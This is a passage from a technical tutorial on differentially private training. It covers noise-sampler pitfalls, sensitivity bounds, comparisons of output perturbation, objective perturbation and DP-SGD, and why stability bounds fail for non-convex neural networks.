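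A fixed seed in public code is as harmful as a published one, and even a secret seed gives little protection if it has few possible values. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, which an ordinary computer can try one by one. An attacker who knows all the other records can train both candidate models, subtract each from the released model, and look for a seed that reproduces one of the differences. Wu and colleagues suggest NumPy's `np.random.gamma` for the noise length, but the generator behind it is meant for simulations and does not resist prediction. The noise should come from a cryptographically secure generator, and the program should not save the seed.

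Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so a noise sampler can return only certain values. Suppose it could return only multiples of 0.01. In the earlier example, the two candidate models were 0.1629 and 0.2439. Adding noise to the first would always give a number whose four decimals end in 29, or 71 if negative, while the second would give 39 or 61. The attacker could tell which model the noise was added to, however large the noise was. Real samplers have much finer gaps, but a release at full precision can still show a similar pattern.

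Tumult's *Tiny bits matter* credits Ilya Mironov with discovering the problem in simple implementations of Laplace noise in 2012. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) extends the attack to Gaussian noise and demonstrates it on deep learning models trained with DP-SGD.

Samplers that produce noise on a fixed grid of values avoid the rounding problem, but *Are We There Yet?* also found that the time they take can reveal the size of the noise. This matters most for a service whose response times an attacker can measure, and less for a model trained offline and published once, since outsiders rarely see how long the sampler took.

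### People with several records

The guarantee protects one record, but a hospital patient may have one record per visit. Replacing g records one at a time moves the model by at most gΔ. With exponential noise scaled to Δ, a person with ten records therefore has a guarantee of 10ε, or 5 in the example. With Gaussian noise at σ = 11.1Δ, the exact condition gives that person a guarantee of about 5.7 for the same δ.

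To give each person the stated ε, the data holder can limit everyone to g records and scale the noise to gΔ. Keeping only one record per person needs no extra noise but leaves less data for training. *How to DP-fy ML* notes that exact duplicates weaken the guarantee in the same way, so a program should remove them or count them towards the limit.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

*How to DP-fy ML* recommends reporting the unit of privacy, the neighbouring relation, the output and the uses of the data that ε covers. For a model with noise added after training, a reader also needs to check the sensitivity bound and the sampler:

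1. What counts as one record, and how many can one person have?
2. Does ε refer to replacing a record, or to adding or removing one?
3. What does the data holder publish? Checkpoints, training losses and accuracy on private test data all count as releases.
4. Does ε cover feature scaling, tuning and the choice of the number of passes, or only the final training run?
5. Do L, β and γ hold for every possible record, with a length limit chosen without looking at the data?
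6. Does the training code match the bound on Δ? Look for independent draws, momentum, incomplete passes, data-dependent stopping and, for strongly convex losses, division by the batch size.
7. Does the noise have the right distribution and scale? Recompute it from Δ, ε and δ, using the exact condition for Gaussian noise, and check that δ is far below 1/m.
8. Does the noise come from a secure generator with a secret seed, and does the sampler account for limited precision?
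9. Can an outsider inspect the code? If not, the reader has to take the answers to questions 4 to 8 on trust.

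## What the noise costs in accuracy, and the alternatives

Noise scaled to Δ can leave accuracy almost unchanged or make the model useless, depending mainly on the loss, the penalty, the number of parameters and whether δ can be above 0. Adding noise to the training objective or to every update instead can provide the same privacy guarantee.

### The 2017 experiments

Wu and colleagues compared their bolt-on method with noiseless SGD and with two methods that add noise at every update. One was a 2013 method by Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate. The other, which requires δ above 0, was from *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited* by Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014). The original version of this second method makes about m² updates for m records, or 3.6 billion for 60,000 records, so Wu and colleagues adapted it to make a few passes over the data and reduced its noise accordingly.

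The main experiments trained logistic regression on three datasets with batches of 50, with δ set to 0 or 1/m²:

| Dataset | Task | Training records | Features | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ten digits | 60,000 | 50, projected from 784 | 0.1 to 4 |
| Protein | Two classes | 72,876 | 74 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| Forest Covertype | Two classes | 498,010 | 54 | 0.01 to 0.4 |

The bolt-on method reached up to four times the test accuracy of the other two private methods with settings chosen on public data, and up to 3.5 times with private tuning. On Forest Covertype, the bolt-on method came close to the accuracy of training without noise at an ε of about 0.05, while the 2014 method needed an ε of more than 0.4.

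Because of the mini-batch error, only the unpenalised half of these runs has the stated privacy. Wu and colleagues give the factor of four as a maximum over both halves, so it may come from a run with too little noise. But they report that their method was more accurate in every test, including the unpenalised ones.

In an unpenalised experiment on MNIST with δ = 0, ε = 4 and single-record updates, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after 20 because the noise grew. Each of the ten classifiers had an ε of 0.4, and at that level the average noise length rose from about 1 after one pass to about 20 after 20. Raising the batch size to 10 reduced the average noise length for 20 passes to about 2, and accuracy returned to 71%.

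The running times do not depend on the noise scale, so they also remain valid. With single-record updates, the rival methods took up to six times as long because they drew a noise vector for each update. They took two to three times as long with batches of 10, and the difference almost disappeared with batches of 500.

These comparisons are weak evidence about DP-SGD today. The rival methods' noise levels came from composition rules that later work greatly improved, so a current implementation would add much less noise for the same ε.

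### A comparison with newer accounting

van der Maaten (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, compared three private training methods on the full 784-feature MNIST images, using softmax regression and repeating each run 100 times. Output perturbation added noise to the minimiser of a penalised loss, objective perturbation added a random term to the loss before training, and DP-SGD used an accountant based on Rényi differential privacy.

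With δ = 0, which DP-SGD does not support, objective perturbation was more accurate than output perturbation. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε up to 1, DP-SGD was the most accurate of the three. Output perturbation also improved greatly with δ above 0, which allows Gaussian noise instead of exponential noise. For the model's 7,840 weights at ε = 1, the exponential noise vector is about 24 times as long as the Gaussian one for the same Δ. Output perturbation became more competitive with fewer features or more training records (up to a million generated digits).

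This is better evidence than the 2017 experiments for choosing between the methods, but the study does not account for the privacy loss from tuning the penalty and the clipping length. It also tests output perturbation only with a penalty, where Δ = 2L/(λm). Van der Maaten did not test unpenalised SGD with batches, which can have a smaller Δ.

### How much the noise raises the loss

Suppose training ends at w and the program adds Gaussian noise κ with standard deviation σ per parameter. If the average loss F is β-smooth, then

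F(w + κ) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), κ⟩ + (β/2)‖κ‖².

The middle term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The expected rise in the loss is therefore at most βdσ²/2. Halving Δ halves σ, which cuts this bound to a quarter.

Logistic regression usually loses far less accuracy, because the noise κ affects a prediction only through ⟨κ, x⟩. If records have length at most 1, ⟨κ, x⟩ has a standard deviation of at most σ, regardless of the number of parameters. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the expected loss rises by at most σ²/8. In the earlier convex example with ten passes, batches of 50, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/m², σ is about 0.018 and the loss rises by at most about 0.00004. With single-record updates, σ is about 0.9 and the bound is about 0.10, which is large for a loss that starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

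### The best possible error rates

Bassily and colleagues worked out how close any private method can come to the lowest training loss in the worst case. The table gives their lower bounds for the average loss, leaving out constants, for L = 1 and parameters confined to a set of diameter 1:

| Loss | δ = 0 | δ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | d/(mε) | √d/(mε) |
| Strongly convex | d²/(mε)² | d/(mε)² |

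The bounds hold even for linear and quadratic losses, so assuming smoothness does not remove them. Noisy SGD with about m² updates reaches both rates in the right-hand column up to logarithmic factors, if the strong convexity γ is not too small.

One-shot output perturbation is also optimal for losses that are both smooth and strongly convex. Zhang and colleagues proved this for gradient descent on the full dataset. The sensitivity is of order L/(γm), and inserting it into βdσ²/2 gives

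βL²d ln(1/δ)/(γ²m²ε²).

For fixed β and γ, this matches the lower bound in m, d and ε. The same argument with exponential noise matches the lower bound for δ = 0. The factor 1/γ² is easy to overlook when comparing rates, but a weak penalty can make it large enough that the model is unusable.

Without strong convexity, output perturbation falls short because better training requires more noise. Let s = ηT be the sum of all the step sizes, and let D be the distance from the starting point to the best model. Gradient descent leaves an optimisation error of up to D²/(2s), so s should be large. The sensitivity bound is 2Ls/m, so the cost of the noise grows with s². The best compromise leaves an error of order

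(LD²√(βd ln(1/δ))/(mε))^(2/3),

which is the rate that Zhang and colleagues proved. The optimal rate has no power of 2/3, and for a number well below 1 that power makes a big difference. With m = 60,000, d = 50, ε = 0.5 and everything else set to 1, the optimal rate is 0.00024 and the one-shot rate is 0.0038.

The shortfall may not matter in practice, because a model trained on m records already has an error of order 1/√m on new data, or 0.0041 here. Zhang and colleagues say that their rate stays below this level when d is smaller than m, but their formula requires d to be below about ε²√m, which is 61 in this example. With more parameters, the error added by privacy can exceed the ordinary sampling error.

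### Running SGD in phases

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) removed this shortfall for smooth convex losses. The best possible excess in expected loss on new records is of order DL(1/√m + √d/(mε)), ignoring the dependence on δ. The paper's method reaches that rate with m gradient computations, the same number as a single ordinary pass.

The method still adds noise to the output of ordinary SGD, but it does so several times. The early noise can be large, since it only has to leave the model close enough for the next phase to recover. Later phases take smaller steps, so they have a lower sensitivity and need less noise. One schedule that works is:

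1. Split the records, without looking at them, into groups containing a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the dataset.
2. Run one pass of SGD over the largest group and average the models from all its updates.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the average, scaled to the one-pass sensitivity 2Lη.
4. Start the next phase from the noisy model, using the next group and a quarter of the previous step size.
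5. Repeat for about log₂ m phases and release the last noisy model.

For example, take m = 60,000, d = 50, L = 1, D = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/m². The first four phases are:

| Phase | Records | Step size | Typical noise length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.0102 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 0.0026 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 0.0002 | 0.025 |

A single pass with the usual step size D/(L√m) would need noise of length 6.4, and nothing would come afterwards to repair the damage.

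To see why the errors stay small, let phase i have mᵢ records, step size ηᵢ and noise σᵢ, and let w̄ᵢ be its average model before noise. The phase starts at w̄ᵢ₋₁ plus noise. The standard analysis of SGD then gives

E[F(w̄ᵢ) − F(w̄ᵢ₋₁)] ≤ dσᵢ₋₁²/(2ηᵢmᵢ) + ηᵢL²/2,

where F is now the expected loss on new records. Since σᵢ₋₁ is proportional to ηᵢ, the noise term is proportional to ηᵢ/mᵢ. Each phase quarters the step size and halves the number of records, so this term halves. The other term falls to a quarter. Adding up all the phases therefore costs only a constant factor more than the first few terms. The first phase starts up to D from the best model and contributes D²/(2η₁m₁). Choosing η₁ in proportion to the smaller of D/(L√m) and Dε/(L√d) then gives the optimal rate. By the last phase the steps are about m² times smaller than at the start, so the final noise is negligible.

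As with private tuning on separate portions, the phases do not have to split the privacy budget, because each record directly affects only one phase. Later phases use only that phase's noisy output and other people's records, so the whole run has the same ε and δ as a single phase.

For logistic regression the gain is smaller than the table suggests, because the accuracy lost to one-shot noise doesn't grow with d. Phases help most when the loss depends on the parameters in a more general way, or when the dataset is so large that only one pass is practical. Feldman and colleagues' method also requires δ above 0. For δ = 0, Lowy and Razaviyayn derived the tightest bounds then known on the loss for new records when output perturbation is applied after any ordinary optimiser.

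### Adding noise to the objective

Objective perturbation draws one noise vector z before training and minimises F(w) + ⟨z, w⟩, where F includes a quadratic penalty. The random term tilts the loss, which moves its minimum.

The privacy proof works backwards from the released model w to the noise z. The gradient is zero at the exact minimum, so ∇F(w) = −z, and each w corresponds to exactly one noise vector for a given dataset. Replacing a record changes ∇F(w) by at most 2L/m, so getting the same w from the neighbouring dataset requires a noise vector within 2L/m of the original. Gaussian noise makes the two vectors almost equally likely. The proof also needs a small correction because each dataset stretches the noise distribution differently.

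If the optimiser stops before ∇F(w) = −z holds exactly, the proof does not apply to the released model. This problem affects van der Maaten's experiments, since a numerical optimiser only approximates the minimum. The usual remedy is Approximate Minima Perturbation, which adds extra noise to the output to cover the difference between the approximate and exact minima.

Watkins and Arora showed in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (October 2026) that the extra noise is unnecessary for penalised linear models such as logistic regression. They run a fixed number of full-dataset gradient steps from a fixed starting point. After enough steps, different noise vectors (within a ball that contains almost all of the probability) still lead to different models, so the proof can also work backwards from the unfinished model to the noise vector z. The starting point must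 not depend on z, because they construct a case in which starting at a multiple of z cancels the noise exactly and leaves no privacy.

In the worked example, 1,500 steps give ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ with a million records, 10,000 features and a penalty of 0.01. A sharper version of the calculation allows 519 steps.

Objective perturbation often reduces accuracy less than output noise does, because tilting the loss moves its minimum least in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Output noise is equally large in every direction, including those where a small move raises the loss sharply. The next table compares upper bounds on the expected rise in the penalised logistic loss for m = 60,000, d = 50, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/m². The last column applies Watkins and Arora's condition on the number of steps.

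| Penalty λ | Noise on the output | Noise on the objective | Full passes required for objective noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.0036 | 15,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.7 | 0.042 | 180,000 |

At λ = 0.01 the limits for output and objective noise are nearly equal, and output perturbation takes much less computation. At λ = 0.0001 the limit for output noise is more than twice the loss of a model that always predicts 50%, while objective noise still allows a useful model. But 180,000 full passes are a lot even for a small linear model, so Approximate Minima Perturbation with a faster optimiser may be more practical.

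### Adding noise at every update

Unlike ordinary SGD, DP-SGD computes the gradient of each record in the batch separately, clips each gradient to a length of at most C, and adds Gaussian noise to their sum. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier. A privacy accountant then adds up the privacy loss over all the updates, which is lower because a given record is in only some of the batches.

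The proof assumes that an attacker sees every noisy update, so it doesn't need to track the distance between two training runs. It therefore applies to neural networks, without requiring convexity, smoothness or a known Lipschitz constant. However, the noise must also protect the intermediate models, even if no one ever sees them. Separate research aims to remove this requirement when only the final model is public.

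Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derive the minimum noise needed to limit an attacker who sees all the updates. For one pass over shuffled data with M updates, the noise multiplier must be at least 1/√(2 ln M). With 60,000 records in batches of 50, M is 1,200 and the minimum is 0.27. Below that, the attacker can tell two neighbouring datasets apart with at least 72% accuracy, starting from even odds. Any valid guarantee with a tiny δ must then have an ε of at least about 0.96.

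The threshold falls very slowly, to 0.19 for a million updates, so splitting a pass into more updates hardly helps. Ertan and van Dijk also found that noise at this level already reduces accuracy substantially in realistic training. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out strong guarantees with very little noise against an attacker who watches the whole run, but it does not address what someone can learn from the final model alone.

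They also describe a common mistake in reported values of ε. Most implementations shuffle the data but calculate ε as if each record joined each batch independently at random. Chua and colleagues had earlier shown that shuffling can give weaker privacy than this calculation implies. The bolt-on method's bound, by contrast, is smallest for shuffled data.

### Can an attacker rebuild a record?

Most of the attacks so far only distinguish between known candidates. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) studied when an attacker can recover an unknown record's features from a linear regression model with output perturbation. They assumed the attacker knows every other record and all the training settings.

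The attack relies on a fact also used in the proof for objective perturbation, that the gradients of all the records and the penalty sum to zero at the minimum. The attacker adds up the known gradients and works out the unknown record's gradient from what is missing. That gradient points along the record's features. Noise in the released model makes this direction harder to recover.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues measure privacy by ρ, which for Gaussian noise is Δ²/(2σ²). They found a sharp change when ρ is close to d, which here is the number of features. If ρ is much smaller than d, no attack on any method with that guarantee can reconstruct the record accurately, provided the attacker knows little about it beforehand. For independent Gaussian features, the squared error of any reconstruction is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the record's average squared length. This lower bound is 82% of the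 average squared length at ρ = d/10 and 14% at ρ = d. If ρ is much larger than d, their attack succeeds for a sensible choice of penalty and clipping.

Typical privacy guarantees have a ρ far below the threshold for images. In the running example, ε = 0.5 gives a ρ of about 0.004, while ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a ρ of about 1. For the 64-by-64-pixel colour images in the ImageNet experiments, d is 12,288, and a ρ that high corresponds to an ε of roughly 13,000.

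This does not justify an ε in the thousands for medical records. The threshold depends on the effective dimension of the data, and it drops to s if the records lie in a known subspace of s dimensions. With ten informative features, the threshold is ρ = 10, which corresponds to an ε of about 31 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker may also want only one fact, such as whether a patient has a diagnosis, and a ρ well above 1 can reveal that even when it is far below the level needed to rebuild the whole record. The attack covers only linear regression with output perturbation, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave DP-SGD and objective perturbation to future work.

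### Which method to use

Output perturbation is a good choice for a linear model trained on many records, with either a fairly strong penalty or a short unpenalised run that uses batches. It's also the easiest option when nobody can change the training code. If the guarantee must have δ = 0, it works best with at most a few dozen parameters.

Objective perturbation suits linear models that need a weak penalty, and van der Maaten's results favour it when δ = 0. The program then has to get as close to the exact minimum as the proof requires, or use one of the two remedies for stopping early. Phased SGD is worth trying for other smooth convex losses with many parameters, especially when the dataset is large enough to train the model well in one pass.

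DP-SGD is the default for most other cases with δ above 0. It had the highest accuracy in van der Maaten's comparison, even for a convex model, and it is the only one of these methods whose proof covers ordinary neural networks. It takes more computing time per update, and the clipping length needs tuning.

When more than one method is feasible, a trial on similar public data is more informative than the error rates, which leave out constants. The trial should use the same neighbouring relation for every method. Otherwise the comparison favours DP-SGD, because its libraries usually report ε for the add-or-remove relation.

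## Why the bound fails for neural networks trained without noise

For convex losses, updates on shared records never increase the distance between two runs, and the bounds used for output perturbation depend on this. A neural network's loss curves downwards in some directions, so smoothness guarantees only that each such update multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηβ. The growth recursion still holds with this factor, but the resulting bound multiplies any early difference by 1 + ηβ at each later update.

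### Exponential growth

With η = 0.01 and β = 1, an update on a shared record can increase the distance by 1%. Growth at that rate multiplies an early difference by about 21,000 over 1,000 updates, and by about 10⁴³ over 10,000 updates.

The real distance cannot get that large, because each run moves at most ηL per update. After T updates the two models are therefore at most 2ηLT apart. A proof can also apply this limit at every update and always take the smaller of the two possible increases, as Chien and Li do in their analysis of noisy training. The table shows the resulting bounds for L = 1 and a single pass in which the replaced record comes first:

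| Updates | Recursion with factor 1 + ηβ | Limit on movement, 2ηLT | Smaller increase at every update | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.054 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 415 | 20 | 12.7 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 200 | 193 | 0.02 |

Smoothness slows the bound's growth only until the distance reaches 2L/β, which takes about 460 updates here. After that, the bound grows by 2ηL per update, as it would if we knew nothing about the loss except L.

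The recursion can still give a small bound for very short training. Let S = ηT be the sum of all the step sizes. The k visits to the replaced record add at most 2kηL, and later updates multiply this by at most e^(βS), so

Δ ≤ (2LS/m) · e^(βS).

With m = 60,000 and L = β = 1, the bound is 0.025 for S = 5 but 7.3 for S = 10. Once βS exceeds ln m, which is about 11 here, the bound is larger than the limit on movement. Ordinary training goes far past this point. In the logistic regression example with ten passes, S was about 2,450. Newer analyses have the same exponential growth. For example, *Stability and Generalization of Push-Sum Based Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs* (2026), which studies training spread over several computers, gives a non-convex bound for constant steps that grows as e^(βηT).

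### Two caps that ignore the size of the dataset

The limit 2ηLT is one of two that hold for any loss with bounded gradients. The other applies if the program projects the weights onto a permitted region after each update, because two models in that region cannot be further apart than its diameter (2R for a ball of radius R).

More data does not reduce either cap. The diameter does not depend on m, and neither does 2ηLT if T stays fixed. If the number of passes stays fixed instead, T grows in proportion to m and 2ηLT rises. With single-record updates, 2ηLT is always m times the convex bound 2kLη.

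The caps don't shrink, because they hold for any two datasets and not only for neighbouring ones. Two runs from the same starting point stay within 2ηLT of each other even if their datasets have no record in common. Noise scaled to this distance therefore hides the replacement of every record at once. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could hardly tell a model trained on the real data from one trained on random labels, so the real model would be hardly more useful than the random one.

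The amount of noise confirms this. With Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/m², σ is 11.1 times the cap. For a network with a million parameters, the noise vector is then about 22,000 times the length of the longest permitted weight vector or, with the other cap, the greatest distance that training could move the weights. Even at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio is more than 1,000. Chien and Li call output perturbation scaled to the diameter "naive", although its guarantee is valid.

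### The non-convex stability theorem

Hardt and colleagues nevertheless proved that SGD on non-convex losses can be stable. Their theorem assumes that the loss is β-smooth, L-Lipschitz and always between 0 and 1, and that the step sizes never increase and satisfy ηₜ ≤ c/t for some constant c. SGD then has uniform stability at level

s ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(m − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

The shrinking steps replace exponential growth with a power of T. A difference that exists after update t grows by at most a factor of

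(1 + βc/(t + 1)) · (1 + βc/(t + 2)) · … · (1 + βc/T) ≤ (T/t)^(βc).

This factor is still large for small t. Hardt and colleagues deal with early differences through what they call a burn-in period, during which the two runs are usually still identical:

1. Pick a cut-off t₀. In a random order, the replaced record comes up within the first t₀ updates with probability t₀/m. In that case, assume the worst and let the loss change by 1.
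2. Otherwise the runs agree for the first t₀ updates. By then the steps are at most c/t₀, and the expected change in loss is at most (2L²/(β(m − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).
3. Add the two contributions and choose t₀ to make the sum small.

For example, with m = 60,000, ten passes and L = β = c = 1, the best cut-off is about 1,100 updates. Each contribution is then about 0.018, so s is about 0.037. On average, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most this amount, which is a useful bound after 600,000 updates.

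The restriction to steps of c/t is severe. Ma, Sui and colleagues explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) that the growth factor is roughly e^(βS), so it stays a power of T only if S grows no faster than log T. When they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, steps proportional to 1/√t gave faster training and higher accuracy than steps proportional to 1/t.

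### Why the theorem gives no privacy

Differential privacy also has to protect the record that comes first. With the same constants and schedule, the bound on the final distance depends heavily on where the shuffle puts the replaced record:

| Position of the replaced record in each pass | Bound on the final distance |
|---|---|
| First | 28 |
| 1,096th, just after the cut-off | 1.0 |
| Last | 0.0005 |

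For the first row, the recursion alone gives 600,000, so the limit on movement provides the smaller bound. Sensitivity is the maximum over all orders, so it is 28 here. Stability is an average over the orders, and early positions are too rare to contribute much to it.

Letting δ cover the early positions would make it too large. The replaced record falls in the first t updates with probability t/m, so excluding the first 1,095 positions requires a δ of about 0.018. Excluding only the first position requires δ = 1/m, which is still far too large. For convex losses, δ could cover unlucky sequences of independent draws because their probabilities fell exponentially with the number of visits, but every position in a shuffle has the same probability, 1/m.

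More recent stability theory doesn't close this gap, since it is mostly about generalisation too. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers clipped SGD on non-convex losses, including gradients with infinite variance. For smooth losses, it bounds how much replacing a record changes the gradient at the final model, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. This doesn't limit the distance between the two final models, because models that are far apart can have similar gradients.

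### Do the assumptions hold for real networks?

So far we have treated L and β as constants. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that nothing known in advance limits the size of a network's gradients. Clipping gradients to norm at most C gives L = C, but the factor 1 + ηβ remains. The program must also clip each record's gradient separately. Ordinary training usually clips the batch average, so replacing a record whose gradient is very large can change the clipped average by up to 2C, instead of 2C/b.

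Smoothness is harder to get because a network with ReLU units has corners where its gradient jumps, so no finite smoothness constant β exists. Chien and Li use a weaker condition, which bounds the change in the gradient by a power of the distance moved, but a jump violates that too. They estimated the constants in this condition on a small two-layer network and explicitly do not claim that it holds for networks in general.

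Smooth activation functions remove the corners but do not bound β. Consider a chain of ten layers with one weight each, which predicts the product of the weights and has squared loss ½(prediction − y)². The curvature of the loss with respect to one weight is the product of the squares of the other nine. If each weight can be as large as 2, the curvature can reach 4⁹, or about 262,000. Without a limit on the weights, the curvature is unbounded.

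In practice, training pushes the curvature up. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured the average curvature of the mini-batch loss along the steps that SGD takes. On small image-classification networks, it typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that level, for every batch size they tried. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the largest curvature of the full-dataset loss settles below that level, especially with small batches. But the recursion follows individual updates, so the mini-batch curvature is the relevant one.

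A valid β must be at least as large as the highest curvature reached during training. This makes ηβ at least about 2 and the expansion factor at least about 3, compared with 1.01 in the first example. Ten updates can then multiply the distance by 59,000. Lowering η may not help much, because the curvature tends to rise to the new value of 2/η.

#### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each record's intermediate values using the mean and variance of its batch. Replacing one record then changes the gradients of all b records in the batch. Even if every gradient has length at most L, the averaged update can change by up to 2ηL instead of 2ηL/b, which is 50 times as much for b = 50. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that this dependence between records also breaks the proof for DP-SGD. Batch normalisation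 also keeps running averages of the mean and variance for later predictions. The released model includes these averages, but gradient updates do not produce them, so a bound on the gradients does not cover them.

*How to DP-fy ML* describes a way to clip each record's contribution to the batch statistics and add noise to those statistics. Group or layer normalisation, which rescales each record using only its own values, is simpler. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of medical applications, found that group normalisation was the most common choice among the private training studies that reported a normalisation method.

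These alternatives stop the mixing but do not make the loss smooth. If all the weights feeding into a normalised layer shrink to a tenth of their size, the layer's output barely changes, so the gradient with respect to those weights grows about tenfold and the curvature about a hundredfold. L and β therefore have no useful upper limit when the weights are near zero.

### A loose bound, but also real instability

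The factor 1 + ηβ usually overstates how much an update increases the distance between the two models. With an upward curvature of a = 2/η, the update multiplies the distance by |1 − ηa| = 1, leaving it unchanged. Growth by a factor of 3 at every update would require equally strong downward curvature along the line between the two models each time. Andreyev and Beneventano's measurements show only that a valid proof has to use a large β.

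Still, a better proof could not save the bound for all non-convex losses. Consider a model with one parameter and the loss

ℓ(w; z) = ¼(w² − 1)² − zw,

where records z lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The loss has valleys near −1 and 1 with a hill between them. Let training start on the hill at w = 0 with η = 0.1. Every record is 0 except the first, which is 0.01 in one dataset and −0.01 in the other.

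The first update moves the two runs to 0.001 and −0.001. Initially, each further update increases the distance between them by about 10%. After about 100 updates the models are at 0.999 and −0.999, and they stay in their valleys. The final distance is 2 whether the dataset has 100 records or a billion. The convex formula gives 0.08 for one pass, so noise based on it would be about 25 times too small.

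*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a smooth non-convex loss on which constant-step SGD provably has a stability level of at least e^(aT/2)/m², for some constant a. The theorem does not assume bounded gradients. If they were bounded, the distance could not exceed 2ηLT, so the exponential growth would eventually stop, as it does in the valleys.

Experiments also show that real networks are very sensitive to small changes early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a ResNet-20 during training on CIFAR-10, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same batches and random choices. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change made only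 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Reordering the hidden units to match the copies did not remove the barrier, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, so the recursion describes these networks poorly. Its growth was also nearly the same for every size of change tested, which matters more for privacy. Larger batches reduce a record's effect on each update, and for a convex loss this lowers the bound on the final distance proportionally. In these networks, however, a smaller initial difference led to almost the same final distance.

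Training was more stable with more warm-up, in which the step size rises gradually at the start, and with a wider and shallower network, but even together these did not remove the early instability. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable for some language models. Kwok and colleagues changed weights instead of records and tested only a sample of changes, so their results give neither an upper nor a lower bound on Δ.

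### Restricted networks with milder growth

Some networks allow larger steps than c/t. Ma and colleagues study homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the weights by q multiplies the output by q^H for some fixed H. The predicted class then depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so Ma and colleagues measure distance between directions. On this scale the step size is ηₜ‖wₜ‖^(H−2).

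For H = 3, they prove a generalisation bound for step sizes proportional to 1/√t. The weights shrink during training in their setting, so the effective step size for the direction of the weights is still proportional to 1/t. The theorem therefore doesn't show that large steps in direction are harmless. It also requires noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the best achievable loss, and its bound is an average over random datasets. A data holder could publish only the direction of the weights, but would still need a bound that covers the worst dataset and the worst order.

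Other work does not rely on the distance between parameters. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that expecting parameters to stay close is often unrealistic, partly because of symmetries such as swapped hidden units. It studies conditions under which the network that fits the data with the smallest weights is stable. Such stability may help explain generalisation, but anyone who publishes the weights still has to protect them.

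A program can also compute bounds for a single training run. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) tracks, for each parameter, an interval that contains every value training could reach if up to a given number of records were added or removed. The intervals are valid for neural networks, and the paper uses them to release private predictions. But they apply only to the dataset used in that run, while Δ is a maximum over all datasets. Scaling the noise directly to such an interval would break the standard proof, because the amount of noise would depend on the private records.

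### Moving the noise into training

Abadi and colleagues considered adding noise to the final parameters but used DP-SGD instead. They wrote that there may be no useful, tight description of how the final parameters depend on the data, and that noise based on a worst-case analysis would destroy the model's usefulness. In one of their DP-SGD examples, each record joins a batch with probability 1% and the noise multiplier is 4. After 10,000 updates, ε is about 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵, under the add-or-remove relation. The recursion's growth factor for the same number of updates was 10⁴³.

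*Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives* (Zhang et al., 2017) makes the same division within a single paper, using output perturbation for convex losses and noise at every update for non-convex ones. The non-convex method draws the number of updates at random, up to m², independently of the data. With L = 1, m = 60,000, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/m², the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 111 per update, while the gradient has length at most 1. The method relies on many small steps, up to 3.6 billion here, to average this noise out. Its accuracy theorem guarantees only that the gradient of the training loss will be small on average at the released model, which could still be far from the best model. The privacy proof requires neither convexity nor a bound on the distance between two complete runs.

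## Adding noise at every step and releasing only the last model

The standard guarantee for DP-SGD covers all the intermediate models, even if the data holder publishes only the last one. When the loss is convex, updates on shared records never move two runs further apart, so a proof can instead give a guarantee for the last model alone. This guarantee holds as long as the intermediate models stay secret, and after long training it can be much stronger than the standard one.

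### Why standard accounting grows without limit

Suppose each update is

wₜ₊₁ = Π[wₜ − η(gₜ + Zₜ)],

where gₜ is the average gradient over the batch, Zₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and Π projects onto a permitted region if there is one. Each update then adds noise with standard deviation ησ to each parameter.

Most of these analyses measure privacy by Rényi divergence. If P and Q are the output distributions under two neighbouring datasets, with densities p and q, the divergence of order α > 1 is

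D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln ∫ p(w)^α q(w)^(1−α) dw.

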